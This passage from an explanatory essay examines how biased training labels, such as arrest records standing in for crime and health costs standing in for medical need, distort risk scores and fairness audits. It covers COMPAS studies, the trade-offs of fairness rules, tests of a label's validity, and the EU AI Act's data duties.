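If m and f are the same for everyone, the formula becomes r = f + (1 − m − f)p. Here r rises with p as long as m + f is less than 1, so people are still ranked correctly, as they were with the clerk's random mistakes. But the scores can be far from the true risks. With m = 0.5 and f = 0.02, true risks of 20%, 40% and 60% become 11.6%, 21.2% and 30.8%. A court that flags everyone above 35% would flag none of these people, although two of the three have true risks above that threshold.

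If m varies with x, even the order can change. Suppose one man has a 40% chance of reoffending, in an area where police miss 60% of offences, and another has a 30% chance, where they miss 40%. With no false records, their recorded risks are 16% and 18%, so the safer man looks more dangerous. If police are instead better at catching people who offend more, perhaps because their fingerprints are on file, the order stays right but the scores exaggerate the differences. A developer cannot tell from the records alone which of these has happened.

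### A fair model that looks unfair

The same errors affect the tests used to check a model. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom reoffend. A model flags 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so it flags 180 + 140 = 320 people in each. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, whether or not the model flagged them, and arrest no one who did not reoffend.

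In the first group, 150 people have an arrest on record, and the model flagged 90 of them. The other 230 flagged people are among the 850 without an arrest, so the measured false positive rate is 230/850, or 27.1%. In the second group, only 75 people have an arrest on record, and the model flagged 45 of them. The other 275 flagged people are among the 925 without an arrest, so the measured rate is 275/925, or 29.7%.

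| | True value, both groups | Measured, police catch 50% | Measured, police catch 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 27.1% | 29.7% |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 56.25% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Share of people with the outcome whom the model misses | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model treats both groups alike, but an auditor would conclude from the middle row that flagged people in the second group are half as likely to reoffend, and that the model overstates risk there. The auditor could not raise the second group's measured share to 28.1%, because police catch only a quarter of its offenders. Even if every flagged person in that group had reoffended, the measured share would be only 25%.

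The last row is correct because police catch flagged and unflagged offenders at the same rate, so the recorded offenders are a representative sample of all offenders.

### How many hidden offences would change the COMPAS results

Nobody knows whether police in Broward County catch offenders with low and high COMPAS scores equally often. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) therefore calculates how much the published results could change under any pattern of missed offences. It calls people who reoffended without a record "hidden recidivists". For simplicity, it assumes that nobody was wrongly recorded as reoffending and that the records of black defendants are complete. Its measure of label bias, α, is the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists.

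Let p₀₁ be the share of white defendants with no new charge but a medium or high score, p₁₀ the share with a new charge but a low score, and so on. Of the hidden recidivists, α₁ have medium or high scores and α₀ have low ones. Moving them to the correct row of the table gives

true false positive rate = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α),

true false negative rate = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α),

true share of flagged people who reoffend = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁).

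Fogliato and colleagues looked closely at α = 0.12, which raises the white reoffending rate from 39% to the 51% recorded for black defendants. The ranges below come from applying their formulas to ProPublica's rounded figures. Each range runs from the case where all the hidden recidivists have low scores to the case where all have medium or high scores.

| | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, α = 0.12 | Black defendants, as recorded |
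|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

The gaps in error rates that ProPublica reported remain even at this level of label bias. To raise the white false positive rate to 45%, about 30% of white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists, all with low scores. The gap in false negative rates cannot close at any α. Only 14% of white defendants had a medium or high score and no new charge, and even if all of them had reoffended, the white false negative rate would still be 35%.

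Fogliato and colleagues also prove that label bias of this kind cannot shrink both gaps. The true white false positive rate is higher than recorded only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists have medium or high scores, and the true white false negative rate is lower than recorded only if more than 52% of them do. If the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps are wider than ProPublica reported.

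Northpointe's defence, that a given score means the same for both groups, is much more fragile. In the recorded data, COMPAS passes a standard chi-squared test of this property with a p-value of 0.49. It would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 were hidden recidivists. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score can be hidden, 30 hidden recidivists are enough to make it fail. These are worst cases, and a failed significance test can reflect a small difference. A second test, which estimates a single gap between white and black defendants across all scores, can fail at α = 0.04 if the hidden recidivists have certain scores, and at about 0.07 whatever scores they have.

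These values of α are easier to judge when converted into differences in policing. If 4% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, black reoffenders are about 1.1 times as likely as white ones to end up on record. At 7% the ratio is about 1.2, and at 12% it is about 1.3. For nonfatal violence, Beck's and Grunwald's figures imply ratios of 1.3 and 1.4. Those estimates come from other places and cover only some of the offences in the COMPAS label, but they make it doubtful that scores calibrated to charges are also calibrated to offences.

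By contrast, when Fogliato and colleagues estimated the miss rates from the COMPAS data itself and corrected for them, the scores still passed the fairness test. But the estimate assumes that some people in each group are certain to reoffend, which the researchers think is unlikely.

Label bias can also make a fair score look biased. The researchers built a score for people sentenced in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2006, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white defendants. The score would pass the fairness test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would mean police missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. Lowering white defendants' scores to correct the apparent overestimate could therefore add bias.

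### The same analysis under other assumptions

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, repeated the COMPAS analysis with software that lets the user change the assumptions. The user draws a diagram of what causes what and sets a limit on how many labels are wrong. The software then searches for the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. Under the original assumptions, it reproduced the earlier bounds.

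The researchers then assumed that, among reoffenders of the same race, the chance of a missing record does not depend on any other feature. Under the same assumption, the white false negative rate in the worked example stays at the recorded 48% however many offences are missing, and the other ranges narrow. At α = 0.12, the white false positive rate is 16%, rather than somewhere between 4% and 29%, and 77% of flagged white defendants reoffended. The gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants then grows from 22 points to 29.

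The assumption is convenient but doubtful. If a long record makes a person both easier to catch and more likely to score high, people who reoffend without being caught will mostly have low scores, and the true false negative rate will be above 48%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security, and advise starting the analysis with as few assumptions as possible.

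They also tried the opposite kind of error, in which every reoffender has a record but some records are false. They call this less realistic for COMPAS, whose label they describe as a conviction, although it is a new charge. If innocent people are equally likely to get a false record whatever their features, the false positive rate computed from the records is correct, because the people without a record are a representative sample of the innocent. False records are unlikely to explain much of the racial gap in recorded reoffending. To account for the whole 12-point gap, about one in five black defendants who did not reoffend would have to be falsely charged within two years.

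The researchers extended the analysis to 14 datasets common in fairness research, training three kinds of model on each. Statistical parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in each group, was the most robust. Predictive parity, which requires flagged people in each group to have the outcome equally often, was the least robust. In one test on the Adult census data, the software allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and up to 5% of people missing from the sample, and the worst-case gap in error rates reached the largest value possible.

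Errors in the outcome cannot affect statistical parity, because it ignores the outcome. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the predictions are right for anyone, so this ranking of measures is not a reason to prefer it.

### When an extra predictor makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding columns to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every column they have because they assume that useful information improves the predictions and useless information does no harm.

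Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. Let Ŷ be the best prediction of Y′ from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)].

The first two terms sum to the variation in the records that Z explains, which equals the average squared change that Z makes to the predictions. This sum can only add to the error. The last term reduces the error if the changes tend to rise and fall with the true outcome. Adding Z therefore reduces the total error only if the true outcome rises by more than half a point, on average, for each point that Z adds to a prediction. When the label is the true outcome, the average rise is exactly one point, so adding Z cannot increase the error.

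In the earlier example, two neighbourhoods had the same 40% rate of reoffending, but uneven policing led the model to learn risks of 20% and 10%. If the neighbourhoods are equally large, a model that doesn't use neighbourhood as an input gives everyone a risk of 15%. Adding that input improves the prediction of arrest, but it only adds error to the prediction of reoffending because the true risk is the same in both places.

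Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for models in which an extra feature, Z, has a linear effect. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, the developer should leave Z out. This pattern can arise when X includes past arrests. Take two people with three arrests each, one from a heavily policed area and one from a lightly policed area. The person from the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to collect three arrests, and so is probably less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be rearrested.

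In the researchers' model of this process, arrests depend on behaviour and the level of neighbourhood policing, each with a weight of 0.4, and past behaviour is related to later behaviour with the same strength. All variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The parameter β sets how strongly the neighbourhood affects behaviour. The simple model predicts later arrests from past arrests, and the complex one also uses the neighbourhood.

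The complex model always predicts arrests better, but it can predict behaviour worse. In the published equations with β = 0, the typical error in predicting behaviour is 0.99 for the simple model and 1.07 for the complex one, compared with 1 for predicting the average for everyone. The correlation between the prediction and later behaviour is 0.16 for the simple model and 0.03 for the complex one. The rule about opposite signs applies only while β is below about 0.09, but the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38. A feature can therefore make predictions of behaviour worse even when it is positively correlated with both the record and the true outcome.

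More information still helps if the error is unrelated to the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for records that equal the true outcome plus independent noise. It also holds for yes/no labels if m and f are constant and add up to less than 1. The errors then shrink each change that a new feature makes to the risk score but don't reverse its direction.

The researchers next used 25,918 real felony cases from a large US county. Their simple model used age and number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data included rearrests but not offences, so they simulated offending with the probability

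logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and ρ is the assumed effect of the district. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending in an ordinary district. In a heavily policed one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1. The simple model predicted the simulated offences better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. Since nobody observes ρ, the result cannot settle whether real tools should use location. It does make the choice depend on a belief about crime and policing that a developer cannot check by measuring accuracy on rearrests.

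A health-care example does not require simulation because the data include a direct measure of health. Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and some of these scores predict spending as a proxy for medical need. In data released for research, using a spending model with 128 predictors selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases than using one with 150 predictors, which added past costs and demographics. Using the smaller model also selected more black patients at every programme size. The released records are synthetic copies that preserve the patterns in real ones.

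### What a calibration test on records can establish

Developers sometimes add group membership to a model so that it is calibrated for every group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study when this helps or hurts. They classify proxies by their place in a causal diagram. A downstream proxy results from the true outcome, as an arrest results from an offence. An upstream proxy contributes to the true outcome, as a relapse into drug use might contribute to later theft.

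A downstream proxy is unbiased in their sense if people with the same true outcome get the record at the same rate in both groups. An upstream proxy is unbiased if people with the same record go on to have the true outcome at the same rate in both groups. The diagrams also assume that a person's other features influence the later event only through the earlier one. For arrest, this rules out police finding someone more easily because of his criminal record.

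The table shows what an analyst can conclude from a calibration test on the record.

| Proxy | Result of the test on the record | Conclusion about the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | Fail | The score fails there too |
| Downstream, biased | Pass | The score usually fails there |
| Upstream, unbiased | Pass | The score passes there too |
| Upstream, biased | Pass | The score usually fails there |

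"Usually" assumes that different causal influences do not happen to cancel out. Noise in an unbiased downstream proxy could hide a difference, so Mhasawade and colleagues need a further assumption before a pass on the record implies a pass on the true outcome. If the labels are yes/no and m and f are the same in both groups, it is enough that m + f is not 1. If police are more likely to catch black reoffenders than white ones, the second row applies to COMPAS, and its good calibration on charges is a reason to expect poor calibration on offences.

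They tested the effect of adding race to a model, using the same kind of synthetic health data, with 48,784 patient-years. A spending model without race failed the test on spending. Adding race almost fixed this, giving black and white patients with the same score similar costs. But black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and adding race widened that gap. In the policing example above, a model given group membership would assign flagged people in the two groups risks of 28.1% and 14.1%, when both should get 56.25%.

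To use this method, an analyst must already know which variables cause which and have at least one unbiased proxy. For health, the researchers treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, but courts have no obvious equivalent.

Even with perfect labels, passing a calibration test is weak evidence of fairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of an official who detains everyone with a risk score of 30% or more. In each racial group, 20% reoffend. The official gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores differences among white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the official detains only black defendants.

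### Does fairness cost public safety?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how much violent crime fairness rules would cause. They give detention a benefit of 1 if the defendant would otherwise commit a violent crime, and subtract the same amount, c, for every defendant detained. Detention is then worthwhile when the defendant's risk is at least c, so the best rule uses one threshold for everybody. Requiring equal detention rates or equal false positive rates generally means using different thresholds for different races.

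"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" trains a model on 3,377 Broward County defendants from ProPublica's data, using violent rearrest within two years as the label and leaving race out of the inputs. Every rule it compares detains 30% of defendants. The rule that applies a single risk threshold to everyone detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent rearrest, that rule detains 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white.

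| Rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at the same number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The data determine the size of these losses but not their sign, because the single threshold is the best possible rule for the chosen label. Any rule that detains different people must do worse on that label, apart from chance variation in the test data. "Violent crime" here also means recorded violent rearrest. The stated rule for selecting defendants has no cut-off date, so the sample may contain the same mistake that Barenstein found in ProPublica's two-year file.

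Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such estimates measure the loss from fairness rules using the wrong outcome, rearrest instead of crime. If racial differences in enforcement distort rearrest data, a fairness rule that lowers accuracy in predicting rearrest might raise it for crime.

Their own experiment gives this argument little support. They trained models to predict whether a person's COMPAS score was above 5, then required equal rates of high-risk predictions. Accuracy fell by 31% for black defendants and 4.5% for others, but this is accuracy at reproducing COMPAS scores, so it is unclear what the loss means for public safety. They then compared the predictions with two-year records. For black defendants, one kind of error fell from 63 cases to 2 and the other rose from 107 to 250. They call the errors that fell false negatives, although their explanation fits false positives better.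 Either way, total errors rose from 170 to 252 for black defendants and from 151 to 172 for others. These errors are also measured against recorded charges, so they cannot show how accuracy at predicting crime itself changed.

The argument itself can still be right. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 higher-risk and 500 lower-risk people, and a court will detain 1,000 of the 2,000. In the first group, the recorded risks of violent rearrest are 20% and 15%. In the second, they are 14% and 10.5%. If the court applies a single threshold to these figures, it detains everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. To detain both groups at equal rates, it would instead detain the higher-risk half of each.

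| | Single threshold | Equal detention rates |
|---|---|---|
| Violent rearrests prevented | 175 | 170 |
| Violent offences prevented, if police catch 50% of offenders in the first group and 35% in the second | 350 | 400 |
| Violent offences prevented, if police catch 50% in both groups | 350 | 340 |

In the court's records, requiring equal detention rates reduces the number of prevented rearrests by about 3%. This reflects a real loss in crime prevention if police catch offenders equally, but if they catch them unequally, the same rule prevents 14% more crime. The records would be identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which is true.

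Corbett-Davies and colleagues could reply that they chose violent rearrest because there is better evidence that arrests track offending for violent crimes than for most others. They could add that a fairness rule is a poor way to correct a faulty label. Equal detention rates work well in the example because both groups have the same true risks. A court that knew how often police catch offenders in each group could correct the scores, apply one threshold and prevent the same 400 offences. If the true risks differed widely, the corrected scores would still give the best result, unlike equal detention rates.

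Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could answer that courts do not know how often police catch offenders, and that until they know, nobody should present a 4% to 9% rise in rearrests as a rise in crime. In the example, equal detention rates prevent more offences once police are more than about 1.07 times (75/70) as likely to catch offenders in the first group as in the second. Beck's and Grunwald's figures for violence as a whole, 1.3 and about 1.4, are both above that threshold. For serious violence, Beck's figure is above it when all such crimes are counted (1.1) but below it when only those reported to police are counted (0.9).

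## How to choose and test a training label

A court that wants a pretrial tool has to choose a label without knowing how often police catch offenders. The developer can make that choice in six steps:

1. State the decision that the tool will inform and the construct that matters for it.
2. Draw the causes of each candidate label.
3. Ask whose outcomes are missing.
4. Ask whether the decision itself produces the label.
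5. Test the label against other evidence.
6. Report what the label records and what is wrong with it.

For example, a county's judges may have to decide, within days of an arrest, whether to release the defendant until the case ends. According to Bao and colleagues, preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the only aims that US courts accept as grounds for pretrial detention. The county therefore needs separate labels for two constructs: whether the defendant, if released, would deliberately flee before the case ends, and whether he would commit a violent crime before then.

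The words "if released" matter because the outcome to predict depends on the type of decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates decisions that grant an opportunity, such as a loan or pretrial release, from decisions that provide help, such as tutoring. The decision-maker needs to know what would happen if the person received the opportunity or, when targeting help, what would happen without it. A developer who doesn't specify which of these to predict may train a model on whatever did happen, which mixes outcomes for people who received the opportunity or help with outcomes for people who didn't.

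The decision also determines how good the label has to be. If the court uses the score to choose who gets a text reminder, a mistake wastes a message, but a mistake in choosing who stays in jail can keep someone there for weeks.

### Drawing the causes

Guerdan and colleagues offer a diagram for the second step. It contains the features the model can see, such as age and criminal record, and the things only the judge can see, such as a relative who came to court. Arrows run from both to the judge's decision, and from the decision to the true outcome and its recorded proxy. They use the diagram to identify five sources of bias in a label, all of which can affect rearrest:

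- **Outcome measurement error.** This is measurement bias, as when police never hear about an offence.
- **Intervention effects.** The decision changes the outcome, as when a man loses his job while in jail and steals after he gets out.
- **Selective labels.** Detention hides the outcome for people in jail.
- **Selection bias.** Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the released defendants differ from the people the tool will score.
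- **Confounding.** Something missing from the data influenced both the judge and the outcome.

In the diagram for the release label, the label is almost the same as the judge's decision, except that it has an extra arrow from the defendant's money. There is no arrow from reoffending to the label, because any new offence comes later. A developer who drew this diagram would probably abandon the label before training a model.

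The third and fourth steps follow from the same drawing. When release is the label, every defendant has one, but the judge's decision produces the label. With rearrest or failure to appear (FTA), that decision determines who can have the outcome, so the developer needs one of the corrections for selective labels, such as comparing lenient and strict judges.

Researchers often skip this work. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a model's predictions. Of these, 66 were designed as if the proxy were the real target, the people and the model had the same information, and the decision had no effect on the outcome.

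### Missed court dates and flight

Failure to appear (FTA), the seemingly natural label for flight, also captures court dates missed because of everyday problems. Bao and colleagues point out that these problems are more common among poor people and also vary by race.

Suppose that 2% of defendants flee, whether they are poor or better-off. Of the rest, 20% of poor defendants and 6% of better-off ones miss a date for ordinary reasons. The FTA rates are then

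0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 21.6% for the poor, and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 = 7.9% for the better-off.

A model trained on failure to appear (FTA) would rate poor defendants 2.7 times as likely to miss court as other defendants, although both groups flee equally often. Fewer than one in ten of the poor defendants with an FTA record would have fled.

A yes/no label for failure to appear (FTA) also ignores the hearings that people attended, so it makes defendants in slow courts, where cases have more hearings, look less reliable. Someone with a 5% chance of missing any one hearing has about a 10% chance of an FTA record if the case has two hearings, and about a 40% chance if it has ten.

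To label flight, the county could count only people who are still missing after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, or who are recorded as having left the state. That would exclude the man who overslept and came in the next morning, but it would still include some people who stayed away because they feared arrest on the warrant. Ordinary failure to appear is a good label when a court is deciding whom to offer text reminders, bus fares or childcare, because the court then needs to know who is likely to miss a hearing for any reason.

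### Four labels compared

The table applies the steps to the county's options. The rates in the fifth row come from the Dane County study, which counted outcomes within a year.

| | Release or detention | FTA | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | The judge's order and whether anyone paid | Attendance at court | Suspected offences of all kinds | Suspected violence, mostly after a report |
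| How poverty affects it | Through unpaid bail | Through work, transport and childcare | Through policing and time in jail | Through time in jail, and perhaps reporting |
| Whose outcome is missing | Nobody's | People in jail | People in jail | People in jail |
| Does the decision produce it? | Yes | No, but jail prevents it | No, but jail prevents it | No, but jail prevents it |
| Share of cases in Dane County | Does not apply | 29.4% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
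| Reasonable use | Studying courts | Reminders and practical help | Studying contact with police | Estimating danger, with checks |

The best of these labels for danger is violent rearrest, narrowed to charges for serious violence filed before the case ends. Its main drawback is that it is rare. If 5.7% of defendants are rearrested for violence, a file of 1,891 cases contains only about 108 such rearrests. The narrower definition would leave fewer, so the county would probably have to pool its data with other counties.

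A single label for "pretrial failure" would contain far more missed hearings and minor arrests than violent crimes, though combining the outcomes would be easier than keeping them separate. A high score would mostly identify people who might miss court, and a judge could easily read it as a warning of danger.

### Tests of validity

Held-out data cannot reveal a faulty label, so Jacobs and Wallach recommend the tests that social scientists use for their measures. One checks reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results), and seven check validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure).

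| Test | What the developer asks | Example from pretrial labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | The same defendant can be "released" or "detained" depending on the judge |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Release and rearrest both pass, since people with long records do worse on both |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Rearrest omits undetected offences and includes false arrests |
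| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Compare arrests with what victims and offenders report |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track some other construct? | Detention tracks wealth |
| Predictive validity | Is it related to relevant facts that the developer did not use? | People with higher violence scores should report more violence in confidential interviews |
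| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-established findings? | Offending should become less common as adults age |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Detaining high scorers produces more "detained" labels |

These tests give degrees of support, and a label can pass several and still be bad. Release, for example, passes the test of face validity. Convergent validity is easy to misuse, as Jacobs and Wallach warn. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, but only because they all share the same weakness. The comparison needs a data source that does not depend on the police.

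The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others, requires no data. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. A perfect model of release would predict judges' own decisions and which defendants could pay bail. A perfect model of failure to appear (FTA) would flag defendants who would miss court because they missed the bus. A perfect model of violent charges would be far more useful to a judge, but it would miss every assault that nobody reported.

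### Does the score predict something else better?

Analysts can now check discriminant validity with a formal statistical test, which Coston (2026) applied to COMPAS in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The analyst names a trait that the score should not predict, such as race. If the score predicts that trait as well as it predicts its real target, there is reason to doubt that it measures what it is meant to.

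The analyst first converts the score into a probability for each of the two outcomes, using held-back cases. Then, for every person, the analyst subtracts the error in predicting the label from the error in predicting the trait:

Δ = error on the trait − error on the label.

The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the trait at least as well as it predicts the label, and rejects that assumption only if the differences are convincingly positive. Passing is therefore evidence that the score is not mainly predicting the trait. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

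COMPAS did not pass for either trait Coston tried, with rearrest within two years as the target. The p-value was about 1 for being under 25 and 0.0255 for being black, just above the cut-off of 0.025 that applies to the smaller of two p-values.

The result for age is weaker than it looks, because the test gives lower errors for rare traits. Coston's figures imply that about 22% of the people in the data were under 25. Giving everyone a 22% chance of being under 25, regardless of their score, would produce an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. Doing the same for rearrest, at a rate of about 45%, gives 0.25. Even a useless score would therefore appear to predict age better than rearrest, and converting the scores into probabilities does not remove this advantage. The problem is small for race, since about half of the people in the data are black.

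The same flaw affects Coston's other example, a model meant to predict success at law school. The model predicted race better than any measure of success for 91% of applicants. But 93% of the people in the dataset are white, so giving everyone a 93% chance of being white would do about as well. A fairer test would compare how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so it can be compared across outcomes. For COMPAS it was 0.702 for rearrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being black. The score was only slightly better at ranking people by rearrest than by youth or race. This is concerning, though some overlap with age is expected if young people do reoffend more. Even if the score had ranked people much better by rearrest, that wouldn't show that rearrest is a good measure of offending, as Coston acknowledges.

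### When cost stood in for need

Hospital models that choose patients for extra care by their predicted costs show how much changing the label can help. Black patients often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less was spent on them. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were black.

Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, also trained their own models on different labels, using the same patients and recorded features for each. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

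"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the health of black and white patients with the same predicted cost. The model had not used health as its training label, and the black patients were sicker. A county could test its own label in the same way, by comparing black and white defendants with the same risk score on a measure from outside police records, such as confidential interviews about offending.

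Changing the label works less well in criminal justice than in health care. The hospitals already had diagnoses and test results, which are close to what they wanted to know, but court files contain no comparably close measure of offending. Violent charges are a better label than any rearrest, but both still depend on police. The hospitals also had later health records for patients the model did not select, whereas a court never learns what a detained person would have done if released.

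### Repairing a flawed label

One response is to use several labels. Guerdan and colleagues describe training a model on one proxy and testing it on others that should also be related to the construct. If a model trained on charges for serious violence also identifies people whom victims later name in surveys or petitions for protection, that is evidence for the label. If it does well only on other kinds of arrest, the agreement may come from errors the labels share. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) also advises developers to look for several possible labels and choose among them with help from experts in the field.

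Another option is to measure the construct more carefully in a small sample. This is practical for flight, because staff could review 300 randomly chosen missed appearances and find out what happened in each. If 30 turned out to be flight, the county would know that about 10% of its FTA labels were correct as measures of flight, with a 95% margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. For offending, researchers can interview released defendants and compare their answers with their records. Bao and colleagues note that researchers in other fields have found self-reports to be a useful addition for measuring crime more accurately. But some people will lie, and an interview cannot show what a detained person would have done.

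An audit like this can supply the numbers for a measurement model, which can then work back from the record to the true outcome. If nobody gets a false record and police catch a share c of reoffenders, the true rate p follows from the recorded rate r:

p = r / c.

In the earlier rearrest example, police caught 40% of poor reoffenders and 25% of better-off ones, so recorded rates of 12% and 7.5% both correspond to a true rate of 30%. An analyst who assumed a 40% catch rate for both groups would estimate the better-off group's true rate at 18.75%. One who knew only that police catch between 20% and 30% of better-off reoffenders would get a range from 25% to 37.5%. Analysts cannot tell from the records which catch rate is right, because the records give only the catch rate multiplied by the true rate.

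*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses a more flexible version. The analyst treats each person's true outcome as unknown and sets a range of plausible values, called a prior, for each quantity the data cannot determine. The model's predictions then reflect that uncertainty.

The researchers tested the measurement model on the simulated crimes and arrests that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had used to show that adding a predictor can make a score worse. It predicted behaviour better than the models with and without the extra predictor, and almost as well as a model trained on true behaviour. But the researchers had centred two crucial priors on the true values, which they knew because they had built the simulation. When they centred the priors on wrong values, accuracy fell. A wrong value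 for the link between neighbourhood and behaviour also made the errors depend on neighbourhood again.

Their second example uses data on real people. Among Americans with diabetes, an estimated 29% of those without health insurance don't know they have the disease, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Models trained on diagnoses therefore underestimated the risk of diabetes, especially for uninsured people. Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that uninsured people have to be sicker before they get a diagnosis, and used published research to set how much sicker. Their predictions then came close to those of a model trained on whether people actually had diabetes. They could make this comparison because a national survey had measured people's blood sugar.

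Criminal justice has no objective test for whether someone has reoffended, and Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that true crime rates can't be measured. A county can still use a measurement model to see how much its scores depend on assumptions about policing. If it doesn't know what to assume, it can use bounds from extreme labellings, though these are often wide. Using any correction that differs by race may be unlawful in the United States, even if it makes the scores more accurate.

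### What to report, and what European law requires

A label's name should describe what was recorded. "New charge for serious violence before the case ends" is clumsy but more informative to a judge than "danger". A useful report also states who is missing from the data, what the developer assumed about them, how often police are thought to catch offenders in each group, and how much the scores change under other assumptions. It should give probabilities as well as categories. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison of tools in which the predicted chance of rearrest for people classed as "high risk" ranged from 10% to 42%.

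Ceccon and colleagues want datasets to carry a standard summary of this kind, which they call a data bias profile. It contains three measurements:

- the difference in size between two groups;
- the difference in how well a model separates good outcomes from bad ones in each group, as a sign of label bias;
- how accurately the other features reveal which group a person belongs to.

Their experiments support the emphasis on labels. Using census data, they trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000. The share of high earners the models correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap only to 9 points, while relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21.

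For courts, the profile is less helpful. On the COMPAS data, the measure of label bias barely changed as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. The experiment also tested false records rather than missed offences, because the researchers relabelled black defendants with no new charge as reoffenders. The profile has no thresholds for unacceptable bias, and Ceccon and colleagues admit that the data alone may not be enough to distinguish a biased label from a real difference between groups. The profile could accompany a report on a label but couldn't replace the other tests.

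The profile was designed partly to help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The original 2024 text also requires them to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which comes close to requiring them to justify the label. A tool that helps authorities judge whether someone will reoffend is likely to count as high-risk. The Act bans such tools outright if they predict crime solely from a profile of the person or from personality traits.

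The data duties are not yet in force for these tools, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed them. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include law enforcement and justice, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly gained time. That seems right for label choice, because developers still have no official standard for testing a label.

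The amendments also affect audits, because a developer cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The new Article 4a, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Income is not in the sensitive category, so this article does not restrict checking whether a label tracks wealth. These duties do not bind an American county that uses an American tool.

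### Should courts predict at all?

Some critics would reject every label in the table, because a court that detains a man over a risk score takes away his freedom for something he has not done, based on how similar people behaved. If the court detains 100 people who each have a 30% chance of committing a violent crime, about 70 of them would not have committed one. A better label makes the 30% estimate more reliable, but the court would still be detaining those 70 people. Liu and colleagues cite Angelina Wang and others, who dispute the legitimacy of decisions based on such predictions. Guerdan and colleagues mention a related argument by Green and Chen, who point out that even with a perfect forecast, a judge would still have to decide how much weight to give a defendant's liberty.

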